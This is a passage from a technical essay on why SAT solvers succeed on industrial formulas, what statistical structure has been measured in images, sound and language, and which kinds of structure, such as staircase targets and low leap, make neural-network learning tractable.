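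In 2026 the main-track winner solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the news page of a research group in Karlsruhe that took part. The group's solver solved 300 on 32 cores within 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 on 800 cores within 200 seconds per formula. The larger machine solved only one more formula with five times the total computing time. Sharing work among 800 cores adds overhead, but the small gain is also consistent with most formulas being either well within the solver's reach or far beyond it.

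These counts don't measure what share of practical problems is easy, because the competition selects formulas partly by difficulty. The 2026 SAT Competition call asks each team for 20 new formulas, at least ten of which should be neither trivial for an old solver nor too hard for the team's own solver. A similar selection happens outside the competition. *SAT Solvers*, a 2009 blog post, reports that Ed Clarke, who won the Turing Award for work on verification, and others said at a workshop that solvers easily handle all naturally arising SAT instances. But engineers who know that a solver will fail on a problem tend to encode it differently or give up on SAT, so fewer hard instances arise.

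### Small random formulas

Random formulas can defeat the same solvers at a far smaller size. To make one, pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability one half. A given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability $7/8$, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average

$$2^n\left(\tfrac78\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. The average falls below 1 when there are about 5.2 clauses per variable. In experiments, most formulas already become unsatisfiable at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average up. This point is the satisfiability threshold.

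The hardest formulas lie near the threshold, where a few hundred variables can make the search impractical. Formulas with far fewer clauses tend to have many solutions, and those with far more tend to contain contradictions that are easier to find.

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved this difficulty for unsatisfiable formulas in 1988, showing that random formulas over a range of clause densities almost certainly have only exponentially long resolution proofs. CDCL therefore takes exponential time on them on average. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, but it doesn't cover algorithms that work in other ways.

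So industrial formulas must be easy because of some property that random formulas lack, not just because SAT is easy on average under this distribution.

### Backdoors

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed in 2003 that many practical formulas have a small backdoor, a set of variables that, given the right values, leaves a formula that quick methods such as unit propagation can solve. They found a backdoor of 12 variables in a logistics-planning formula with nearly 7,000. Anyone who knew which 12 they were could try all 4,096 combinations of values in moments.

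A solver has to find the backdoor first, and there are about $3\times10^{37}$ sets of 12 variables to choose from. Solvers don't try these sets one by one, but the existence of a small backdoor doesn't by itself explain how solvers guess its variables.

Sometimes the backdoor is easy to find but doesn't help. If we add 9,900 variables in trivial clauses to a hard formula with 100 variables, the original 100 form an obvious backdoor. It contains only 1% of the variables, but it has $2^{100}$ combinations of values. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) proves that some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but hard to assign values to.

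Measurements of whether backdoor size correlates with solving time are also mixed. Mull and colleagues mention experiments that found a correlation, but point out that backdoor sizes are hard to estimate, which limited all of these experiments. Li and colleagues cite work that found no strong correlation, and note that industrial formulas can have both large and small backdoors.

### Communities of variables

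Another proposal is that industrial formulas fall into loosely connected parts. We can draw a formula as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The graph has good community structure if we can divide the dots into groups with many lines inside them and few between them. The usual measure is modularity, which compares the share of lines inside groups with the share expected by chance. It is close to 1 for a graph that divides cleanly into many groups.

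Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found in 2012 that industrial formulas have much higher modularity than random ones. In later experiments, solvers tended to be faster on formulas with high modularity. Modularity is an appealing explanation for solvers' speed on industrial formulas because a formula with two completely separate parts can be solved as two smaller problems.

Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity isn't sufficient to make a formula easy to solve. The main idea of their worst-case proof is to copy a formula. If we make 100 copies of any hard formula, each with its own variables, no clause connects two copies, so the modularity is at least $1-1/100=0.99$. The copies together are satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a solver that was fast on every highly modular formula would be fast on every formula.

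The average-case result is more interesting, because nobody would expect an engineer to produce 100 copies of a hard formula. Giráldez-Cru and Levy proposed a random model meant to resemble industrial formulas. It divides the variables into $c$ equal communities. With probability $p$, the variables in a clause all come from one community, and otherwise they come from different communities. The expected modularity is at least $p-1/c$. Mull and colleagues prove that when $c$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/10}$, CDCL almost certainly takes exponential time on unsatisfiable formulas from this model.

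That limit allows very few communities, since $n^{1/10}$ is about 4 for a million variables. The theorem covers formulas with a few huge communities, each of which can contain a hard random formula. It fails for communities of logarithmic size, because if there are enough of them, at least one is almost certainly contradictory by itself, and that contradiction has a short proof.

Their experiments suggest that the size of the communities affects solving time more than the size of the formula does. With about 270 variables per community, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long to solve as formulas with 3,000.

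Mull and colleagues point out that community structure might reduce the running time even if it stays exponential, say from $2^{n^{1/2}}$ to $2^{n^{1/4}}$. For 10,000 variables, that would cut the number of steps from $2^{100}$ to 1,024. Industrial formulas could therefore be easy at the sizes engineers use and still become infeasible at larger ones. Mull and colleagues doubt that this fully explains why these formulas are easy, because many of them are large.

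### Communities within communities

Li and colleagues responded to these counterexamples by dividing communities into smaller ones until no further division improved modularity. They expected industrial formulas to have this nested structure because people tend to build hardware and software out of modules that contain smaller modules. If the smallest communities have few variables, they can't contain a large random formula.

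They collected 10,869 formulas of five kinds, including verification problems, cryptographic problems and random formulas. A statistical model identified the kind of formula with about 99% accuracy from 49 features of the hierarchy and the formula. A second model accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of a solver's running time. That is a good result, but they fitted the second model to only 1,880 formulas, leaving out those that the solver finished almost at once and those it failed to solve in 5,000 seconds. The second model therefore predicts how long the solver takes on formulas it can solve, which is a slightly different question from why it can solve them.

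They also generated artificial formulas to vary one feature at a time. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. (This makes the formula a third larger too, but size alone would hardly explain such a jump.)

Li and colleagues proved that strict enough limits on the connections between communities exclude the kind of large, densely interlinked subgraphs that proofs of hardness usually rely on. They could not prove that good hierarchical structure makes a formula easy, and they constructed formulas that have good values on several of their measures but no resolution proofs of polynomial length.

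### No accepted theory

No accepted theory predicts which industrial formulas are easy. Li and colleagues divide the proposed measures into those that support a proof of fast solving and those that predict the running times of real solvers, and report that no measure does both for a large share of industrial formulas. Backdoor size and treewidth (how far a graph is from being a tree) belong to the first group, and modularity belongs to the second. SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, but by algorithms other than CDCL, and many industrial formulas are easy despite having large treewidth.

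Moshe Vardi and Li's co-author Vijay Ganesh review the question in a chapter of *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, edited by Roughgarden, and also treat it as open. In a talk on *Boolean Satisfiability*, Vardi describes complexity theorists and solver engineers as two groups that rarely meet and barely share a technical language.

A full explanation would have to show why easy unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs and why solvers can find them. Short proofs alone aren't enough, because Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed in 2019 that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a resolution proof of roughly the shortest possible length. Smoothed analysis explains at least part of why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice, but no comparable explanation exists for CDCL.

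There may not be a single explanation. Mull and colleagues note that some types of industrial formula are easy for known reasons that don't apply to other types.

### Structured formulas that stay hard

Some formulas are highly structured and still hard. *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) gives the pigeonhole principle as an example. A formula stating that 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, with no two in the same hole, needs only 110 variables, one for each pigeon-hole pair. The arrangement is obviously impossible, but the length of the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

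The formula is hard for resolution because resolution can't use a short counting argument and has to handle separately arrangements that differ only in which pigeon is which. A preprocessor can detect such symmetries and add clauses that leave only one arrangement of each type, which makes pigeonhole formulas easy. SAtRes reports that the winners of both the main and the parallel track in 2026 used a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma. Systems of parity equations are another case where a formula's structure helps only if the solver's method can use it. Resolution can need exponentially long proofs to show that such a system is contradictory, while Gaussian elimination shows it quickly.

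To verify a new 32-bit multiplier, an engineer can use a SAT solver to check whether its output differs from a trusted multiplier's on any of the $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs. The resulting formulas have long been known to be hard for CDCL solvers, even for much shorter numbers, and engineers often use algebraic methods instead.

Finding a multiplier's inputs from its output is harder still. A formula can state that a given number is the product of two smaller ones, with the bits of the factors as variables. For a 2,048-bit number, long multiplication needs about a million AND gates and a similar number of adders, so the formula has a few million variables. Industrial formulas of that size are often easy, but a solver that could reliably satisfy formulas like this one would break RSA encryption at a common key length.

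Cryptographic hash functions also produce hard formulas. A hash function turns a message into a short string, and its designers try to ensure that nobody can work back from the string to a message. Li and colleagues included formulas that encode this task for SHA-1 and SHA-256. Their model accounted for only 48% of the variation in running time on cryptographic formulas, the lowest figure for any of the five kinds. They write that neither their experiments nor earlier ones explain why these formulas are hard for CDCL solvers.

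### The comparison with learning

NP-completeness is a poor guide to how well an algorithm will do on problems from a particular source. Engineers use SAT solvers to check large chip designs, but if we knew only that SAT is NP-complete, we might have predicted that nobody could do this. Using the Ingenia theorem to predict how hard it is to learn from human data has the same weakness.

Someone who wants to reverse a hash function faces a particular instance that, as far as anyone knows, has no regularities that help. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it draws the broader conclusion that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Its reason is that one may be able to solve a particular instance by exploiting its regularities.

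The SAT record gives no direct evidence that human behaviour is learnable, because SAT solvers work on formulas and not on records of what people do. Easy verification formulas and hard cryptographic formulas both describe circuits that people designed, so human origin doesn't settle whether a problem is easy. Human behaviour could resemble either kind of formula, or parts of it could resemble each.

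The SAT record weakens the demand that critics name a parameter that makes human behaviour tractable to learn. Nobody has found such a parameter for industrial SAT, although solvers have worked well for decades, so a missing explanation is weak evidence that a task is infeasible. But the reason to believe that industrial formulas are easy is that solvers have solved them. Nobody has yet built an AI that behaves like a human in general, so an appeal to unknown structure in human behaviour has no comparable support.

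Success is also easier to confirm in SAT. If a solver finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it against the clauses. If it reports that none exists, the competition requires a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. In 2025 the checkers had up to 45,000 seconds per formula, nine times as long as the solvers, and a formula counted as unsolved if checking its proof took longer.

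A learned program has no such certificate, and we can only test it on samples. If it responds acceptably in each of 1,000 new situations, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of situations from the same source. But a program that fails badly in one situation out of 100,000 would pass this test 99% of the time. Somebody also has to judge whether each response is human-like, which is less clear-cut than checking a clause.

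This difference hardly matters for AI-by-Learning, where a program only has to beat chance by a small margin, but it matters much more for the claim that a system behaves like a person in every kind of human situation.

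## What structure has been measured in images, sound and language?

In objecting to the Ingenia theorem, Guerzhoy assumes that human data have structure that Hirahara's encrypted committees lack. Researchers have spent decades measuring regularities in photographs, recorded sound and written text, but nobody has measured the structure of human behaviour as a whole.

### Photographs

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the strength, or amplitude, of these patterns in six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece. In all six, the amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the number of waves across the picture, so stripes ten times finer were about a tenth as strong. In pure noise, broad and fine stripes are equally strong.

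Power is the square of amplitude, so it falls as $1/f^2$. Doubling the frequency cuts each pattern's power to a quarter, but the next octave has four times as many patterns, so every octave contains about the same total power. The statistics therefore stay the same when the camera moves closer or further away. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, calls this scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of natural images. Field used a small sample and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions, but Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, report that many researchers have found exponents near 2.

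The spectrum captures only part of an image's structure. Simoncelli and Olshausen show random noise with the $1/f$ spectrum of a photograph, and it has no edges or contours. If we flatten the spectrum of a photograph, its edges remain visible.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be added together to rebuild pieces of natural scenes, using as few patterns as possible for each piece. Their program started with random patterns and, after training on hundreds of thousands of pieces, produced short, edge-like strokes, each with its own position, direction and width. These strokes are much like the patterns that excite cells in the first stage of the visual cortex. Where one stroke is strong, its neighbours tend to be strong too, partly because real scenes contain long contours.

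People can use such regularities to fill in gaps. In 1987 Daniel Kersten asked people to guess missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. A pixel with 16 equally likely levels carries 4 bits of information, but their guesses suggested about 1.4. At that rate, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels carries about 92,000 bits instead of 262,000. Photographs would then be a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but there would still be about $2^{92{,}000}$ of them, too many for a learner to store a response to each.

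### How many dimensions does a picture have?

A photograph of a clock with one moving hand may have a million pixels, but a single number, the angle of the hand, determines them all. The intrinsic dimension of a collection of data is the number of variables needed to describe it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of standard image collections from the distances between similar images in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021).

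If points lie along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the expected number of neighbours. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. In high dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie near the edge of the search area, at almost equal distances. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

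$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give an estimated dimension of about 6, and neighbours at 0.97, 0.99 and 1 give about 49. Pope and colleagues combined such estimates over many images. For ImageNet, they found between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on $k$, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, they found between 13 and 26.

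They also tested the method on images whose dimension they could control. Some came from a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a dog, with all but a few held fixed. Others were CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added in a chosen number of directions.

| Images | Dimension by construction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated dogs, 8 free numbers | at most 8 | 6 to 12 |
| Generated dogs, 32 free numbers | at most 32 | 16 to 28 |
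| Generated dogs, 128 free numbers | at most 128 | 20 to 32 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise in 256 directions | at least 256 | 20 to 28 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise in 2,560 directions | at least 2,560 | 136 to 197 |

The method estimates low dimensions well but can greatly underestimate high ones. Pope and colleagues suspect they had too few samples, which makes sense because finding close neighbours in hundreds of dimensions takes an enormous collection. The estimates for ImageNet lie in the range where the method starts to fail, so the true dimension could be much higher. For CIFAR-10, this method gave 21 with five neighbours, while three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96.

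*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a newer approach that uses a network trained to remove noise from images. The network's corrections point back towards the set of real images, so real images vary along the directions it doesn't correct. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this approach finds 66 dimensions for images of the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The older method gave 7 to 13 for the whole collection of handwritten digits. Even 152 is well below the 784 pixels in each image, so the finding that these images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels still holds, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

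Intrinsic dimension affects learning. When Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds, the networks needed more samples as the number of independent values used to generate each image rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the images, which adds pixels but no new variation, made almost no difference.

Low dimension can't be the whole explanation, though. A cube in 26 dimensions has about 67 million corners, and if the label at each corner were unrelated to the others, a learner would have to see every corner. The standard ImageNet training set has only about 1.3 million photographs, yet networks learn from it, so the labels must also vary in some fairly simple way from one image to another.

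### Speech and text

Sound has a regularity similar to the one Field found. In 1975 Richard Voss and John Clarke measured how the loudness of radio broadcasts changed over time. For both speech and music, the power of the slow fluctuations fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency of the fluctuation. If the loudness at each moment were independent of earlier loudness, the spectrum would be flat. A $1/f$ spectrum means that loudness varies on many timescales at once, as it does when syllables form sentences and sentences form conversations.

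In a classic 1951 experiment on text, Claude Shannon showed people a passage of English and asked them to guess the next letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated from how often people guessed right that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when they could see the previous 100 letters.

Language models can now predict the next character from much longer passages than Shannon used. A model that gives the actual next character a probability $p$ can encode it in $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the average over real text is an upper limit on the true uncertainty. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek measured this average with four models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). At 100 characters of context, it agreed with Shannon's range. On web text it kept falling until at least 10,000 characters, so text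 from several pages earlier still helps to predict the next character. On poems it seemed to level off.

They also checked for long-range dependence without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In web text, the information that one character carries about another falls roughly as distance to the power $-0.12$ at large distances, so making the distance ten times greater reduces the information by only about a quarter. The amounts are tiny, however, and in Wikipedia articles they drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

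*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used 500 books and 500 long scientific documents to estimate predictive information, which is the information that one stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length. Single characters give a cruder measure of how well earlier text predicts later text. Doubling the length of both stretches multiplied the predictive information by about 1.5, and this held across lengths that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Cutting the earlier text into chunks and shuffling all but the last one reduced the predictive information, and smaller chunks reduced it more.

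This is evidence of structure, but the structure isn't simple. Lufkin and colleagues cite an argument that if such growth continued forever, no model with finitely many parameters could describe the source. Real books have finite length, so the measurements can't show whether it would. Computer code and formal mathematical proofs followed a different pattern, so the same law doesn't hold for everything people write.

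### Why related words stay close together

Nearby words still help most in predicting a word, partly because of grammar. In "Mia put on the coat her sister had lent her", "put" is one word away from "on" and three from "coat", a total of four. In "Mia put the coat her sister had lent her on", the distances are eight and two, a total of ten. The other grammatical links have the same length in both sentences.

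In 2015 Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Edward Gibson added up the distances between grammatically linked words in sentences from 37 languages. They compared the totals with those for random reorderings of the same sentences that kept the grammatical links. The real sentences had smaller totals overall, a tendency linguists call dependency-length minimization.

Limits on human memory may explain why local relations are so common in language. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that listeners must compress speech as it arrives or lose it, and *A commentary on "The now-or-never bottleneck"* (2015) lists the prevalence of local relations among the implications of their theory.

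Futrell and Michael Hahn proposed a more precise version in 2025, arguing that languages keep predictive information low because a listener has to remember whatever part of the past helps predict the future. In their simulations, codes under pressure to keep predictive information low developed something like words and phrases, with separate parts of a message expressing separate parts of the meaning. Real languages also had lower predictive information than artificial alternatives. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) likewise describes grammars as keeping prediction computationally tractable.

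Suppose a toy language names animals with two syllables, and that 90% of animals are small and 90% are brown, independently of each other. One code uses the first syllable for size and the second for colour, so the first doesn't help predict the second. Another code also uses the first syllable for size, but uses the second to mark whether exactly one of the two features is unusual, which is a small parity. Both codes identify the animal equally well, but in the second code the first syllable gives 0.21 bits of information about the next, so pressure to reduce predictive information favours the first code.

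The pressure disappears if each feature has a 50% chance of being present, because then neither syllable helps to predict the other in either code. Low predictive information therefore doesn't completely rule out parities. It is also consistent with the growth that Lufkin and colleagues found, since a language can have less predictive information than its alternatives and still have more of it in longer texts.

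### Experiments that destroy the structure

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Standard networks still learned to reproduce all the training labels, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures because the labels had no relation to the images. The photographs kept their spectrum, edges and low dimension, so structure in the inputs alone is not enough for a network to learn to label new pictures.

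For language, researchers have scrambled the text instead. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, on altered versions of English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has when predicting the next word or part of a word.

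The model did worst when every sentence was shuffled at random. It did somewhat better when all sentences of the same length were shuffled the same way, and better again when words were shuffled only within small groups. Reversing sentences made less difference. Moving a verb's ending four words to the right made the least difference, although the model still predicted the ending's position less well than in a version closer to English.

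Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards local relations, which human languages share because people process them in real time. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, a critique from 2025, objects that the hard languages are simply more complex or more random. This is right about the random shuffles, which destroy information that no learner could recover. It is partly right about the shuffles that depend on length, because a learner must work out a separate rule for every length. The objection is much weaker for shuffles within groups of three, where one short rule would recover the original English. GPT-2 still did worse on these than on English, but only slightly.

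Later experiments disagree about how general the effect is:

- Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained the same kind of model on 12 languages. In all but Italian, the real language had a lower perplexity than every scrambled version of it. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three.
- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that the method of Kallini and colleagues does not carry over to other languages, and that models often prefer the impossible versions.
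- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final training loss of 0.83 for natural language, against 1.63 for a version with a parity-based negation rule and 1.81 for a reversed version. It trained only one model for each version, and its large penalty for reversal is hard to square with the small one that Kallini and colleagues found.

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes to look for model designs that separate possible from impossible human languages more cleanly. Such designs would matter for using models to study how children learn. But human text can be learnable without this separation, because a learner's bias that suits human text can also suit many languages that no human would speak.

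### Simple inputs and simple responses

Micah Goldblum and colleagues give a more general account of why such biases work in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They argue that real data tend to be simple, meaning that they have short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased toward simplicity in the same sense. Simple data are rare among all possible data, since fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all strings, but the data sets people collect seem to come mostly from the simple minority.

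Goldblum and colleagues test whether a network can compress the labels of a data set. Random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down. If a compressed network and a list of its mistakes take fewer bits, the labels must follow some rule that the network has found. They report that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences even before any training. The data sets tested may not be representative, though, because researchers tend to publish and reuse data sets on which some method works, just as engineers avoid sending a SAT solver formulas that it can't handle.

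The dispute between van Rooij's group and its critics depends on how regular people's responses are, and compressing labels measures that regularity. The spectrum, edges and intrinsic dimension of photographs describe only the situations people respond to. They would stay the same if people responded by a rule as hard to learn as parity.

Text is a better source of evidence, because writing is something people do. Shannon's range implies that more than 70% of the 4.75 bits per letter are predictable from the preceding letters. But text seldom records what the writer could see, wanted or had just heard. A model's score also can't distinguish the writer's free choices from rules that are too hard for the model to find. At one bit per letter, a 1,000-letter message leaves up to 1,000 bits unexplained, and an unknown number of those bits may follow such rules.

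## Which kinds of structure make learning tractable?

Photographs vary in fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and earlier text helps predict later text even several pages away. Neither fact proves that an efficient learner exists. To find out which properties help, theorists assume one, then either prove that some learner can exploit it or construct data that have the property and are still hard to learn from.

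### Low dimension is not enough

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface of low dimension. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Bobak Kiani, Jason Wang and Melanie Weber prove that this assumption alone doesn't make learning tractable, even if the surface bends only gently.

Their inputs are lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the targets are networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They measure how gently a surface bends by its reach, which is the largest distance $R$ such that every point closer than $R$ to the surface has only one nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A small reach means the surface either bends sharply somewhere or comes close to touching itself.

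A function can be hard to learn even when the data lie on a single curve. A Gray code lists all strings of $n$ bits so that each differs from the next in only one bit, such as 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. If we treat each string as a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, we can draw a curve that passes near the corners in this order, with rounded turns of radius 1/2. The curve has one dimension, since the distance along it determines every point, but for 100 bits it is about $10^{30}$ units long. If we pick a random point on it and round the coordinates to 0 or 1, every string of bits is about equally likely. Learning a parity of the rounded bits is therefore essentially the same as learning parity on uniform inputs, which is hard for statistical-query learners.

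Gentler bends require repeating each bit. With nine copies of each bit the turns can have a radius of 1.5, but 900 coordinates then encode only 100 bits. In general a reach of $R$ uses up about $4R^2$ coordinates per bit. The theorem states that if the dimension of the surface is fixed and its reach grows no faster than $n^\alpha$ for some $\alpha<1/2$, a statistical-query learner may need at least about

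$$\tau^2\,2^{n^{c}}$$

queries, where $\tau$ is the allowed error in each answer and $c$ is a positive constant. Kiani and colleagues also prove a version for all efficient learners under cryptographic assumptions. The hardness disappears if the reach grows faster than $\sqrt n$, but the longest diagonal of the cube is only $\sqrt n$, so such a surface is almost flat.

A more useful condition is that a learner can cover the surface with samples. For a fixed dimension $d$, the number of samples needed to put almost every new input within $\varepsilon$ of an old one must grow only polynomially in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This holds if the surface curves at least as much as a sphere of some fixed size, which keeps it small. It also holds under standard regularity conditions if the surface's volume grows only polynomially. The learner can then give each new input the label of the nearest sample,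 because the networks in question have a fixed number of layers and moderate weights, so their outputs can't change very fast between neighbouring inputs.

Experiments showed the same contrast. When inputs came from a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples were enough for networks to learn, however many coordinates the inputs had. On the winding curve, networks failed once the inputs had many coordinates, even with new samples at every training step.

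The positive theorem gives no practical guarantee for photographs, because the number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=26$, the lowest dimension estimated for ImageNet, that factor is $10^{26}$. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real images belong to a category that neither theorem covers, because their dimension varies so much. Their estimates for small pictures of clothing ranged from 125 dimensions for one type of garment to 596 for another.

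### Learning one term at a time

Kiani and colleagues' hard case combines a simple-looking source of inputs with parity, so it is natural to ask which targets are easier than parity. If we write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose the inputs are 100 fair random bits, three of which matter, and compare the targets

$$g(x)=x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

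The learner doesn't know which three bits these are. Because $g$ is a parity of three fair bits, a learner looking for correlations has to search through all 161,700 triples, and getting two of the three bits right gives it no sign that it is close.

With $f$, it can find the bits one after another:

1. Average the output times each single bit. The average is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other 99 bits.
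2. Average the output times $x_1$ times each remaining bit. Only $x_2$ gives 1.
3. Average the output times $x_1x_2$ times each remaining bit. Only $x_3$ gives 1.

This takes 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 checks, although $f$ contains the same three-bit parity as $g$.

Gradient training can use the same clues. At the start, a product of $k$ out of $d$ bits contributes a signal of about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ to the gradient for the relevant bits. With 100 bits, the signal is about 1 for $x_1$ alone but 0.01 for a product of three. Once the network responds to $x_1$, the second bit becomes easier to find, and then the third.

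Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named such targets in *The staircase property*. A target has this property if, for every product of two or more bits it contains, it also contains the same product with one bit removed. They prove that certain networks learn these targets in time polynomial in the number of bits, the number of terms and the range of the coefficients. The proof applies to networks trained one neuron at a time. It also requires the same random rule to govern all the connections and starting weights in a layer, so nobody can build a learning algorithm such as Gaussian elimination into the wiring.

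In an experiment with ordinary gradient training on 30-bit inputs, a five-layer network learned a staircase ending in a product of ten bits almost perfectly, and it learned the terms in order of length. With the same settings, the network learned nothing useful when trained on the ten-bit product alone.

### The leap

Real targets may have missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the largest gap that a learner has to cross. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sets of bits in the target's products, then

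$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_i\ \bigl|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\bigr|.$$

The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that for almost all choices of coefficients, standard networks need about $d^{\,\text{Leap}-1}$ training steps, or about $d$ if that is larger. The table applies this to 100 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms.

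| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The second target lacks the original staircase property, because it has a product of three bits but no product of two. It still has a leap of 1, because its single-bit terms already reveal two of the three bits in that product. An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), showed that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for networks with one hidden layer to learn in a number of steps proportional to $d$.

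Abbe and colleagues prove the more general conjecture only for some targets on Gaussian inputs, with one hidden layer and a modified training procedure. They also trained a network in the ordinary way on inputs of 100 random bits, where the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of bits. A method that only adjusts the weights of features chosen in advance can't use the shorter products to find the longer ones, and would need on the order of $100^{14}=10^{28}$ samples.

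A small leap doesn't guarantee that learning is easy if many bits matter. The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as $d$ grows. Abbe and colleagues describe a target that is a sum of all the relevant bits, with different weights, plus the parity of many of them. A learner can tell from the sum which bits matter, so the leap is 1, but the parity may still be hard for a standard network to compute.

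### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

A parity with no shorter terms can also become learnable if the input distribution changes. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) study the parity of an odd number $k$ of secret bits. Half of their inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the secret bits are either all $+1$ or all $-1$, and the remaining bits are random.

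In this second half, every secret bit equals the label, because the product of an odd number of $-1$s is $-1$. Over all the inputs, each secret bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, while the other bits have none. After the first gradient step, some neurons can pick out the secret bits. The network can then learn the parity from the sum of these bits, even on the uniformly random inputs. Methods with features fixed in advance fail on this task unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with $k$.

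A learner could find the secret bits without seeing any labels, because any two secret bits agree in 75% of these inputs, whereas other pairs agree in 50%. The theorem also requires $k$, the number of secret bits, to be at most about $n^{1/10}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. If the unknown constant in that bound were 1, a parity of three bits would require at least about 59,000 input bits.

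In a more realistic test, Daniely and Malach trained a network to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits in a strip was odd. It reached almost 80% accuracy, while methods with fixed features barely beat chance. But three digits is few, and in a similar experiment with pictures of lines, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that training slowed as the number of pictures per example grew.

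### Layers of synonyms

Language and images have parts that contain smaller parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of structure in an artificial setting, the random hierarchy model. Each class can produce any of $m$ groups of $s$ high-level features. Each of these can in turn produce any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The $m$ groups a feature can produce are synonyms. The rules are chosen at random once and then stay fixed, and no two features can produce the same group.

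Here is a small example with two classes, two levels and pairs of symbols:

| Class or feature | Can produce |
|---|---|
| "yes" | PQ, PR or RR |
| "no" | QP, QQ or RP |
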